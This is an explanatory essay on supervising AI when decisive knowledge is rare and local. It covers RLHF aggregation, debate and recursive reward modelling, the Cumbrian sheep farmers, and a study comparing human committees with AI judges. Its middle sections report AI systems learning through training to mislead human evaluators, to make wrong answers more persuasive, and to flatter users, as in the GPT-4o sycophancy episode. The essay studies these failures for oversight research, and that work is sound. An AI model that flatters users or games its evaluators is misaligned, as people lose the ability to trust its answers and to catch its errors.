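# Overseeing AI when only a few people hold the knowledge that matters

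## How human judgement supervises AI, and where rare knowledge drops out

Human oversight of AI is the use of human judgement to train, test and monitor AI systems. Most of this judgement comes from generalist raters, competent people with no special knowledge of the case they are judging. They can tell a clear answer from a muddled one, and they can look up anything that has been written down. But some errors are visible only to a situated expert, someone who knows a particular place, machine, community or craft through long contact with it. This person may have no credentials and may struggle to explain what is wrong. There may be two such people in a group of hundreds. AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems behave as people intend, has not yet solved the problem of how a system could learn from those two when its developers cannot easily tell them from the rest.

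Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that human judgements enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to supervising systems in use. One bottleneck they list is "expertise-limited verification", where the supervisor does not know enough to check the work. AI models now do part of the grading. In constitutional AI, for example, a model criticises outputs using principles that people have written. Even so, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that oversight today "bottoms out in human judgement".

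### From comparisons to a training signal

The standard way to train AI on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors as raters, selected by a screening test. They first wrote example answers for the AI to imitate. Then they ranked between four and nine of the AI's own answers to the same prompt, and the researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so that nine answers gave 36 comparisons. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that comparisons help with the inconsistency of the scores people give.

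The researchers next fitted a reward model to the pooled comparisons. This is a second language model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single number, r(x, y). For each pair, fitting reduces the quantity

−log σ(r(x, preferred answer) − r(x, rejected answer)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t).

The difference between two rewards then represents the log odds that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. A difference of zero means an even chance, and 1.1 means odds of about three to one. In the last step, the AI answers prompts the raters never saw, the reward model scores the answers in the raters' place, and an algorithm adjusts the AI towards higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

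Ouyang and colleagues also checked whether the model reflected only the preferences of the people they had hired. They split the labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the fifth group with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This suggests that one set of contractors can stand in fairly well for another recruited in the same way. It doesn't show how the method treats a fact that none of the 40 labellers knew.

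Later methods change the training process more than the data. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, explains that direct preference optimisation skips the separate reward model and trains the AI directly on the chosen and rejected answers. The AI still learns from the same pooled pairs.

### Work that the supervisor cannot judge alone

RLHF assumes that raters can recognise a good answer. Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI on tasks where raters cannot reliably do this without help. Anthropic's *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022) framed the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the relevant skills. It proposed testing the methods on tasks where specialists succeed but unaided non-specialists and current AI systems fail. The specialists supply the right answers, and the experiment measures how close a method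 brings everyone else to those answers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes one such method. Two AI systems receive a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes. In one example, the question is where to go on holiday, and one debater answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, but the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare all possible holidays, because the dispute has narrowed to the passport service. This small final question is called a leaf question because it sits at the end of a branch in the tree of possible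 arguments. The method depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which builds up the judge's abilities in stages. Developers first train an assistant by ordinary reward modelling on a task that people can judge. The assistant then helps people judge the outputs of a more capable system, and the developers fit that system's reward model to the assisted judgements. The new system can help train its successor, and so on. One hypothetical example is an AI that writes fantasy novels. A person would take far too long to read and assess every draft, so assistants summarise the plot and report on how the characters develop, and the person uses these reports to judge the novel. The underlying assumption is that for many tasks people can evaluate a result more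 easily than they could produce it.

### The pumping station: an invented example

Suppose a water company asks an AI for a maintenance plan for a pumping station, and the AI drafts two. Plan A postpones the main pump's overhaul until next year because the pump's pressure gauge shows a healthy reading. Plan B has the crew check the gauge against a second instrument before scheduling the overhaul, which takes a day and looks fussy. Two hundred people rate the plans, and 198 prefer Plan A. The other two, 1% of the pool, have worked at the station and know that the gauge has read high since a repair. The true pressure is lower, the pump is more worn than it appears, and under Plan A it will run until it breaks. These two raters hold decisive knowledge, meaning knowledge that would reverse the verdict if taken into account.

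An aggregation rule turns many judgements into one verdict. Under majority voting, Plan A wins by 198 to 2, and the two dissenters would have to win over 99 other raters to change the result. Averaging also gives them little influence. If the 198 give Plan A eight out of ten and the two give it one, the mean is 7.93 instead of 8.00. However strongly they object, two raters in 200 can lower the mean by at most 0.09 on a scale from one to ten, by changing their scores from ten to one.

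With a reward model, the objection is lost less visibly. If all 200 compare the plans, 99% of the comparisons favour Plan A, and the best-fitting difference in reward is ln 99, or about 4.6. The dissenters make this gap smaller than it would be if everyone agreed, but Plan A still gets the higher reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) starts from the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF with a drift penalty, in which training multiplies the probability of each output by e^(βr), up to a common factor. Here r is the output's reward and β measures how strongly training favours higher reward. Training therefore multiplies the odds of Plan A over Plan B by 99^β. An AI that used to write the two plans equally often will write Plan B about once in a hundred times at β = 1, and about once in ten thousand at β = 2.

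Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for information that affects raters' choices but never reaches the reward model. The rater's identity is usually hidden because developers pool the comparisons anonymously. They proved that a reward model fitted to such data, when every pair is equally likely to be drawn, ranks outputs by Borda count, which is the average probability that raters prefer an output to the alternatives. A Borda count measures how often people prefer an output, not how much the choice matters. Suppose 198 of 200 raters each put the benefit of Plan A at one unit, while the other two each put the loss at 200 units. The average value of Plan A is (198 − 400)/200, or about minus one, but it still wins 99% of the comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a college-admissions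 chatbot that learns to say less about grants for poor students because most of the customers who rate it are well off.

There the raters want different things, whereas at the pumping station they all want a working pump, and 198 of them would presumably change their minds if they heard about the gauge. The reward model can't distinguish these situations from each other, or either from a careless click. The text of the plans doesn't mention the fault. Disagreement is also common. Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time, so one contrary vote in a hundred would hardly be noticed.

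### What training for approval leaves behind

So far the pool has only outvoted two people. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to expect worse. The paper is about the proposal to let AI agents take over alignment research, but the part of its argument called "optimisation pressure" applies to any system that developers train on human approval.

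The first premise is that some tasks lack clear criteria for success, and that human judgement on some of them is consistently wrong in the same direction.

Premise 2: Where developers train AI on human judgements of such tasks, the signal records approval, which does not necessarily indicate correctness.

Premise 3 is that training moves the AI towards whatever the judges approve of. Errors that the judges notice lower the AI's reward, so training removes them. It has no comparable way to remove errors that the judges miss.

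Premise 4: The people who review the finished work share a blind spot with the people who supplied the training signal, so their errors are correlated.

Conclusion: The errors that remain are concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch.

Bowkis and colleagues support the first premise with examples from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, widely accepted a luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light, without evidence for it. The pumping station satisfies the premise in a more ordinary way, since its 198 raters are sensible people who lack one fact. It is also a more hopeful case because someone in the pool already has the right judgement, whereas there may be nobody to ask when a whole profession is wrong.

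Premise 3 most needs evidence, though how much depends on what it is taken to claim. If it only describes which faults remain after training, it is close to arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of the AI's plans contain a fault, that any rater could see the fault in 80 of them, and that the other 20 have faults like the misread gauge. If training removes 90% of the visible faults and none of the others, 28 faulty plans remain, and the share with hidden faults rises from 20% to 71%. The AI is much safer overall, but a reviewer who finds few errors in its work now has less reason than before to think that it contains few.

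The claim that training makes hidden errors more frequent or more convincing needs its own evidence. *EvalSafetyGap* treats the gap between what training rewards and what people want as something to measure in each case, since it need not grow with stronger optimisation. Shapira and colleagues showed that light training makes a flaw more common if, among the outputs the model already produces before that training, flawed ones earn a higher average reward than sound ones. Plans that trust the gauge would meet this condition, because raters find them cheaper and tidier. If raters had no preference, training would leave the proportion of such plans roughly unchanged. Shapira and colleagues found such reward gaps to be common in their experiments on models' tendency to agree with a user's false beliefs.

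*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known direct test with people. In it, 35 evaluators had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long stories, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each of its programs. After RLHF, the evaluators approved more of the outputs, but correctness barely improved. The share of wrong answers about stories that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with another. The share of wrong programs accepted rose by 18.3 percentage points.

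These figures are now hard to rely on. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward model never received the stories, and that the AI received versions cut so short that 86–88% of the examples did not contain enough to answer the question. When they supplied the full text, used a newer base model and allowed step-by-step reasoning, RLHF raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, without human evaluators. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but dispute that the experiment represents normal practice.

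Yet a judge that has not read the story is much like a rater who has never seen the pumping station. When Chandna and colleagues withheld the full stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the earlier pattern, in which reward rose as accuracy fell, did not return. Training without the decisive information therefore taught the AI little that was true. Whether it also teaches persuasion seems to depend on details of the set-up. Some evidence that it can comes from work with AI judges. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a model trained against a judge that has no reference answer can learn to make wrong answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

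### Errors that come to light later

Bowkis and colleagues grant that in most domains iteration corrects errors that reviewers miss, because later experiments or the behaviour of a working system reveal them. Joe Carlsmith, in the essay *Can we safely automate alignment research*, sees some reason for optimism in humanity's good record of evaluating normal science. Repeated trials can also fix faults in AI systems themselves. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reports success on ten kinds of failure, all measurable with public benchmarks or automated auditing tools, but cautions that the result may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

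One episode at OpenAI supports both the worry and the reply. In April 2025 the company prepared an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that some expert testers said before the launch that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy (flattering and agreeing with users). The standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the model, so OpenAI released it. The rollout finished on a Friday, and by Sunday the sycophancy was clear. On Monday the company began to restore the previous version.

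Aggregate approval had overridden a few people who were right to be uneasy but explained their unease poorly, and use exposed the mistake, which was corrected within days. That speed depended on conditions that a pumping station lacks. ChatGPT's fault appeared in many conversations at once, and OpenAI could undo the update in about 24 hours. A misread gauge shows up as a broken pump at one site, perhaps a year later, and the AI's developers learn nothing from it unless somebody traces the breakdown to the gauge and reports it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that in alignment research, the first sign of an over-optimistic safety assessment could be the deployment of a dangerous system. Where failures come quickly and do little harm, however, waiting for them may well take less effort than searching a pool of 200 people for the two who know.

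## What makes knowledge local, tacit, rare and decisive

Only two of the 200 raters know about the pumping station's gauge. No course would have taught them what they know, they may struggle to explain it, and it changes the right answer. These four properties of their knowledge often occur together, but any can occur alone, and each undermines a different part of oversight. A developer who deals with only one, for instance by recruiting a much larger pool, may still end up with the wrong plan.

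### Rarity and sampling

Knowledge is rare when few people in the population that a developer recruits from have it. If a share p has it and the developer picks n raters at random, the chance that none of them has it is (1 − p)^n. When p is 1%, that chance is 67% for 40 raters, the size of the team that OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, and 13% for 200 raters. The developer needs about 300 raters for a 95% chance of including at least one person who has the knowledge.

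How rare knowledge is depends on which group of people the developer asks. Every farmer in a valley may know how sheep behave on open hillside, while almost nobody in the country as a whole does, so twenty people from the valley could judge a grazing plan better than 10,000 people chosen at random nationwide.

### Local knowledge and credentials

The standard account of local knowledge comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central economic planning. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) contrasts scientific knowledge, which consists of general rules, with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place". Its examples include a machine that nobody is fully using, a surplus stock that could cover an interruption in supply, and a cargo ship with empty space. Hayek granted that a committee of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge,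 although he added that this only moves the difficulty to choosing the experts. But no committee could gather all the knowledge of particular circumstances, because that knowledge is scattered among many people and the circumstances keep changing.

A credential is evidence that someone has learned general rules. An engineer with a doctorate in pumps knows how gauges fail and may well think to check this one, but she can't know from her training that it has read high since the repair. A developer who replaces generalist raters with qualified engineers will get better judgement about pumps in general, but perhaps not about this one.

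More data may not help either. Hayek pointed out that statistics lump together items that differ in location and quality, and that these differences can matter a great deal for a specific decision. He wanted to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot", who would learn about the rest of the economy from prices. When tin becomes scarce, a few people know why and change what they buy. The price rises, and thousands of other users economise on tin without learning the cause. Ratings do not convey knowledge as prices do, because a trader who is sure of something can buy more and so move the price further, while a rater who is sure still has only one vote.

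In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), a book on why large government schemes fail, the political scientist James C. Scott wrote about a more skilled kind of local knowledge, which he called metis. His definition, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics quotes, covers "a wide array of practical skills and acquired intelligence" that people use to respond to surroundings that keep changing. The blog post *High modernism and expert knowledge* (2010) picks out scientific forestry as a particularly clear example in the book, because Scott contrasts it with what local people knew about the forest. Hayek's shipper with half a cargo has a fact that he could pass on by telephone, whereas a person with metis can keep working out the right response as conditions change. A developer who interviewed that person once would record only the responses that suited that day.

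### Tacit knowledge and argument

Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist who became a philosopher, gave tacit knowledge its name. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". People can recognise a familiar face among a million others, but usually can't say how they do it. Polanyi's article *The Logic of Tacit Inference* (1966) gives a rule for staying upright on a bicycle. A cyclist tilting by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. Cyclists do this without knowing the rule, and learning the rule does not teach a beginner to ride.

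Polanyi's explanation is that people rely on many small clues while attending to the face or the ride as a whole. They are aware of the clues only through what the clues add up to. Focusing on the clues can even spoil the performance, as when a pianist concentrates on his fingers and seizes up. If that is right, developers who make raters justify every judgement step by step could make some of the best raters worse.

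How someone asks the question also matters. Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, describes how British police helped witnesses assemble a likeness from a file of 550 facial features, though the result was still only one clue among others. He also recounts that Klaus Fuchs hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice from photographs, and recognised him only when investigators showed a film of the man walking about. Similarly, a pump operator might see nothing wrong with a maintenance plan on a screen, yet notice the fault immediately if she stood beside the pump.

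Tacit knowledge is hard to use in any method that relies on argument, including debate and written criticism, because someone has to give a reason that a judge can weigh. An operator who can only say that the plan feels wrong will probably lose to a clear, well-written case for trusting the gauge.

How serious this difficulty is depends on why the knowledge is tacit. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), the sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge is what people could describe if someone made the effort to draw it out. Somatic tacit knowledge is what the body can do, such as balancing on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge comes from living in a society, and includes knowing how to use its language in the right way at the right moment. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, Collins ranks the relational kind as weak, the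 somatic as medium and the collective as strong, based on how much each resists being made explicit.

This ranking gives developers a rough guide to what an interview can achieve. Patient questions may be enough for relational knowledge. Somatic knowledge may have to be measured instead, and Collins notes that a robot with fast enough reactions might ride a bicycle using Polanyi's formula. Collective knowledge is harder to collect once and for all, because a phrase that was harmless in a town last year may be an insult there now. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) questions whether collective knowledge exists, arguing that Collins's evidence concerns only social interaction and does not establish that a group holds anything collectively. On either view, a developer would have to consult members of the community.

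Collins's earlier fieldwork illustrates a different limit. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. Every scientist who succeeded had learned something essential through personal contact rather than from written sources alone. The length of a wire called the top lead mattered, but early builders copied short leads from working lasers without knowing this. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this can hardly be tacit knowledge, since nobody seems to have known anything about the lead. The objection seems right, and it matters in practice. If a crew's habits keep a machine running for reasons no one has noticed, a developer could consult the entire crew about a plan that changes those habits and hear no complaint.

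Collins and his colleague Robert Evans also studied people who can talk competently about a practice but can't do it themselves. Collins's *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004) places this ability between knowledge of stated facts and practical skill. People acquire it through long conversation with practitioners, as a sociologist might learn to discuss a branch of physics without running an experiment. Such a person could be very useful in oversight, for example by questioning the pump operators and explaining their worry in terms a judge can follow. But a developer who chooses raters by how well they talk about pumps might select this person and reject the operator who would have spotted the fault.

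### Decisive knowledge and averaging

Whether knowledge is decisive depends on the question. The operator's knowledge of the gauge would reverse the verdict on the overhaul but is irrelevant to a plan for repainting the building. A developer therefore can't rely on one fixed list of knowledgeable people for every output it wants to check.

Averaging many judgements works well when people make different errors, because the errors tend to cancel. Suppose that each rater's score equals the true value plus an error b that everyone shares and a random error of typical size σ that differs from rater to rater. The typical error of the average of n scores is then

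√(b² + σ²/n).

If the raters' shared error b is 3 points on a ten-point scale and the standard deviation σ of their individual errors is 2, four raters will be wrong by about 3.16 points and 400 raters by about 3.00. The larger pool barely reduces the error because almost all of it comes from a fact that none of the raters know. But it does make the scores look more precise, which may persuade the developer that the matter is settled.

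### Similar cases with different remedies

Specialist knowledge can be just as rare. Perhaps only fifty doctors in the world understand a certain disease. But if they have published what they know, a developer can look it up, hire one of them, or use an AI trained on their papers.

Some knowledge stays local because people keep it secret. Commoncog, a website on business expertise, notes that Collins's category of relational tacit knowledge includes what people don't want to share as well as what they don't know how to share. An operator who caused a fault during a botched repair could explain it in one sentence, but protecting him from blame would help more than asking him more skilful questions.

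A difference in values can also look like special knowledge. One test is to tell the majority what the minority knows. If the majority still prefers its original plan, the disagreement may be about what people want.

Finally, an AI may know something that no person does. An AI with access to years of sensor readings might detect the faulty gauge before anyone on the crew. The developer would then need to get the AI to report what it has found, and searching for the right human would be wasted effort.

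### Sheep farming after Chernobyl

The best-known study of local knowledge and official science concerns sheep farmers in Cumbria, in the north of England. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) draws on long interviews with farmers who worked on the fells, the region's high open hillsides. In May 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident, rain deposited radioactive caesium there. Scientists and politicians at first dismissed the effects as negligible. On 20 June the government banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in several areas. Scientists predicted that the ban would last about three weeks, but the government extended it indefinitely. The ban initially covered about 500 farms in Cumbria, and 150 of them were still restricted when Wynne wrote.

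The prediction failed because the scientists had relied on observations of alkaline clay, which binds caesium so that plants cannot absorb it. The fells have acid peat, where caesium stays mobile, so it passed from the soil into the plants and back into the lambs.

The farmers did not correct this mistake, and nothing in Wynne's account suggests that they could have. The missing knowledge was about soil chemistry. Some ecologists later told Wynne's team that they had known the contamination would last and had told the government so, but were ignored. Correcting the largest error in the case therefore seems to have required a different kind of scientist.

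The farmers' knowledge also mattered when scientists tested whether bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, would reduce contamination. The scientists spread it on hillside plots at different concentrations and fenced sheep into each plot, with other sheep on untreated land for comparison. The farmers warned that sheep used to roaming would lose condition behind fences, which would ruin the experiments. The scientists ignored the warning, and later quietly abandoned the experiments for the reason the farmers had given.

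Officials also advised farmers to keep lambs longer on the valley pastures, where the grass was cleaner. But valley grass is so scarce on these farms that one farmer said the pasture would "be reduced to a desert in days", which would also harm the next year's lambs. Farmers who followed official advice to wait before selling had extra costs, and some lost compensation because they missed the sales deadline.

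The warning about fences fits three of the four definitions fairly well. It was decisive for whether the experiment would work, though not for whether bentonite binds caesium. It was local, since training in radioactivity would not have supplied it, and the farmers stressed that conditions differed between farms in the same valley. It was extremely rare nationally. If two people worked on each of the 150 farms, a random sample of 10,000 from the British population of about 57 million would have only a 5% chance of including any of them.

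But the warning was hardly tacit, because the farmers told the people running the experiment about the problem with the fences in plain words, before it was too late. Their expertise might still count as relational in Collins's scheme, since Wynne describes it as an unwritten craft that each generation learned by word of mouth and apprenticeship. But the scientists needed to give some weight to an argument they had already heard, rather than find a better way of drawing out hidden knowledge.

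The Cumbrian case is good evidence that local knowledge can decide a question, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Wynne relied heavily on the farmers' own accounts and did not count how often their warnings were wrong. In *The aestheticising vice*, a critical review of Scott's book, Seabright describes winegrowers who trusted textbook knowledge and became millionaires. He says that nobody expects the story to end well when he begins telling it, and he suspects a general bias against such stories. *Woolly thinking in the field*, in Times Higher Education, reviews a collection of studies that seem to be modelled on Wynne's. According to the reviewer, the local people in them had great difficulty with the science and rarely knew where to find reliable information.

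### When intuition deserves trust

When an expert has a strong feeling but no explanation for it, a developer needs a way to decide whether to believe it. Daniel Kahneman had long studied errors of intuition, and Gary Klein had long studied people whose intuition works, such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree, but in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) they settled on two conditions for trusting an intuitive judgement. The environment must contain valid cues, meaning signs with a stable relationship to what happens next, and the person must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor substitute for either condition, because people tend to feel sure when their information is consistent, even if it is flimsy.

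Nurses in an intensive care unit for newborns met both conditions. Some of them could detect a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first describe how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and gradually identified the cues. Some were missing from the medical and nursing literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A generalist rater who had carefully studied adult infections would have taken these opposite cues as evidence that the baby was well. The researchers later confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to create a training programme.

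In a "wicked" environment, people learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein give an example, taken from earlier writers, of a doctor in the early twentieth century who often had a hunch that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, and his hunches kept coming true. But he did not wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself.

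This doctor would pass many of the tests a developer might think of. He had years of contact with his ward, his knowledge was rare and hard to put into words, and he had an excellent record of prediction. The record is misleading because his own actions produced the outcomes he predicted. A pump operator could build a similar record if the crew neglected every machine she distrusted. Past accuracy is therefore much better evidence when the person could not have influenced the result.

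Other experts have plenty of experience but make the same mistakes as each other. Kahneman and Klein cite an account of baseball scouts who, despite ample opportunity to learn, paid too much attention to a player's appearance and too little to other important variables. Asking ten scouts instead of one would not help much if all ten overvalue the same physique.

Kahneman and Klein also think most professionals are skilled at some of their tasks and not at others. Auditors, for example, may be good at checking accounts receivable and much less good at noticing signs of fraud. The boundary is hard for the professionals and the people watching them to see.

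### A local belief about Sellafield

The Cumbrian farmers illustrate this problem too. Many of them believed that the caesium had come from Sellafield, a nuclear reprocessing plant close to the restricted area, and some believed that none of it came from Chernobyl. One reason was that the contamination lay in a crescent near the plant, and one farmer had noticed that steam from its cooling towers hit the fells where the readings were highest. Another was that a reactor at the site had caught fire in 1957, and the authorities had kept much of what happened secret. The farmers seldom said this in public because they had relatives and neighbours who worked at the plant.

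Scientists replied by measuring the ratio of caesium-137 to caesium-134. Caesium-134 decays much faster, so older material contains relatively little of it. The ratio was typically about ten to one in material from Sellafield and about two to one in fresh fallout from Chernobyl. For at least a year, officials said that the samples clearly pointed to Chernobyl. They later admitted that only about half of the caesium had come from there, and that the rest came from other sources, including nuclear weapons tests and the 1957 fire. The test was less clear-cut than it sounded, because if Chernobyl and older Sellafield material had each supplied half of the caesium-137, the mixture would have had a ratio of about 3.3 to one, still much closer to Chernobyl's.

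The belief that some of the caesium was there before the Chernobyl accident was true, but many local people firmly held the stronger, false belief that Chernobyl was not responsible. The farmers had asked the ministry for the right evidence, measurements of the fell-tops from before the accident, but the ministry did not supply any.

Kahneman and Klein's conditions help explain why the same farmers could be right about fences and wrong about Chernobyl. A farmer who overgrazes a valley or pens in a hill flock sees the result within weeks. But caesium is invisible, and farm work had never taught farmers where it came from. A developer who had learned from the bentonite experiment to trust these farmers would have been right to trust them about sheep. But the developer would have accepted a false conclusion by trusting them as much about Chernobyl, and overlooked half of the caesium by ignoring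 them.

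## How often people catch errors that AI misses, and whether that will last

Recent studies go beyond single cases like that of the Cumbrian farmers and count the errors that people catch and AI misses. They mostly tested ordinary raters or specialists, so they give only indirect evidence about how useful a pump operator's judgement is.

### Where people were right and AI was wrong

Shi and colleagues compared human and AI judgement on 3,957 items from eight datasets, all with reference answers. The items involved deciding, for example, whether a household robot should refuse a task, whether an AI's report to its manager is deceptive, or whether statements about a culture are true. In July and August 2026, 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements. Three people answered each item without AI help, and three more answered it with each of two kinds of AI help. The researchers treated the most common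 answer in each group of three as a committee's verdict.

Committees working alone were right on 62.5% of items, and Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%. They often failed on different items:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

Let H be 1 when the committee is right and 0 when it is wrong, and let A be the same for the AI. Shi and colleagues define two quantities:

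Opportunity: Ω = Pr(H = 1, A = 0)

Risk: R = Pr(H = 0, A = 1)

The opportunity is the share of items on which replacing the AI's answer with the committee's would correct an error, here 12.7%. The risk is the share on which it would introduce one, here 15.5%. The AI alone was right on 65.3% of items, so a perfect chooser, who picks a correct answer whenever either side has one, would be right on 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. The perfect chooser's gain over the better single source equals the smaller of the opportunity and the risk. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash instead of Sonnet, the opportunity was 13.2% and the perfect chooser reached 76.6%.

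People and AI still tended to find the same items hard. If their errors had been independent, the opportunity would have been 62.5% × 34.7%, or about 21.7%. But a second AI would have helped less than the people did. The correlation between Sonnet's and Gemini's results was 0.60, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. On seven of the eight datasets, committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did, although the committees were less accurate overall.

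The figure of 12.7% comes from tasks chosen to leave room for improvement, so it does not describe AI's work in general. Shi and colleagues kept only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. They rejected a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model was already right 95.8% of the time. On that task, the opportunity cannot exceed 4.2%, however good the people are.

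Many of the human corrections also seem to have required ordinary good sense. On one set of household tasks, committees refused 48 unsafe requests that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that the committees accepted. The committees didn't need to know a particular kitchen to recognise the unsafe requests. Sonnet was better at recognising harmless requests. It correctly accepted 15 that the committees refused, and they correctly accepted one that Sonnet refused.

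### What the cultural questions measured

Shi and colleagues recruited their 416 raters through Prolific, an online platform, from a pool of people who do tasks for AI developers. They didn't choose any of the raters as situated experts, so the result estimates what generalist raters add to AI.

The 1,227 questions about cultural knowledge look like an exception. Each offers four answers, and the rater marks each answer as true or false. Committees got 71.0% of the questions right, Sonnet 72.8% and Gemini 67.0%. On about 11% of the questions, committees were right and Sonnet was wrong, which might suggest that some raters were drawing on their experience of living in the culture.

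Many of the human corrections may reflect how the questions are built rather than special knowledge of the culture. Exactly one answer is true in 93% of the questions. Among the questions that only one side got right, the committee was right 96 times and Sonnet 23 times when Sonnet had marked several answers as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right 133 times and the committee 20 times. Most of the human corrections therefore came where Sonnet had marked too many answers as true. A rater who assumed that only one answer could be true would avoid this kind of mistake without knowing anything special about the culture, though they would still have to pick the right answer. A developer might get much of the same benefit by telling the AI that usually only one answer is true.

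Another dataset comes closer to local knowledge. Raters and AI see two AI replies to a user and judge which one the user preferred, which only that user knows. On the test items, committees agreed with the user 46% of the time and Sonnet 53%. In one example, the user asked about the harmful effects of music on hormones, and one reply ended with a question about a film the user had watched. The film had presumably come up earlier in the conversation, which neither the raters nor the AI could see. Both AI assistants treated the question about the film as out of place, but the user had preferred the reply that included it.

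All three raters who worked alone also chose it, while all six who had AI help chose the other. Shi and colleagues caution that, because the earlier conversation is missing, disagreeing with the user does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. The raters who agreed with the user did not know about the film either. But the example shows that a sensible remark can look like a mistake to a judge that lacks one fact, just as checking a gauge that seems to be working can look like a waste of a day.

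The committee rule also limits what the study could detect. If one rater in three knows the answer and the other two make the same mistake, the study records the committee as wrong. Even when the other two disagree with each other, the rater who knows gets no extra weight. One question asked for a Danish film director whose year of birth fitted two clues. One rater, working alone for nearly ten minutes, correctly named Nicolas Winding Refn, but the other two each named a different director. The measured opportunity therefore leaves out errors that only one rater caught, which matter most when knowledge is rare.

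### Why AI help can waste human corrections

The raters with AI help used one of two methods. In Top-N, Sonnet offered three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In iterative subtask delegation, Gemini split the question into smaller ones, answered those for which it had high confidence, and left the rest to the rater.

Overall accuracy barely changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with delegation. But on the items that Sonnet got wrong when working by itself, committees were right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% with Top-N. On the items that Gemini got wrong, they were right 36.2% of the time without help and 21.8% with delegation. On items the AI had right, help improved raters' accuracy by 7.3 points with Top-N and 11.5 points with delegation. Their answers had become more like the AI's. This raises accuracy where the AI is reliable,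 but it also makes people less likely to catch the AI's errors, which is the reason for asking them.

Shi and colleagues collected data from the groups in separate rounds and cannot show that they assigned people to groups at random, so the comparison does not prove that the help caused the whole drop. Two details still make it plausible that the help had an effect. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its other two suggestions was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time. On the cultural items with delegation, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters were mostly reviewing its work.

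In one deception item, an AI trading agent buys shares after receiving insider tips, then tells its manager about the tips and says it considered them. The reference answer is "not deceptive", and all three unaided raters agreed. Sonnet's suggestions included an argument for each verdict. All three raters who saw them called the report deceptive, though they felt less confident than the unaided raters had. Similarly, a pump operator who is unsure how to justify her worry could drop it when shown a well-argued maintenance plan.

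One remedy is to collect human answers before showing anyone the AI's, and then decide whose answer to use on each item. Shi and colleagues call the program that decides a router. Its accuracy is

Pr(A = 1) + Pr(chooses human, H = 1, A = 0) − Pr(chooses human, H = 0, A = 1).

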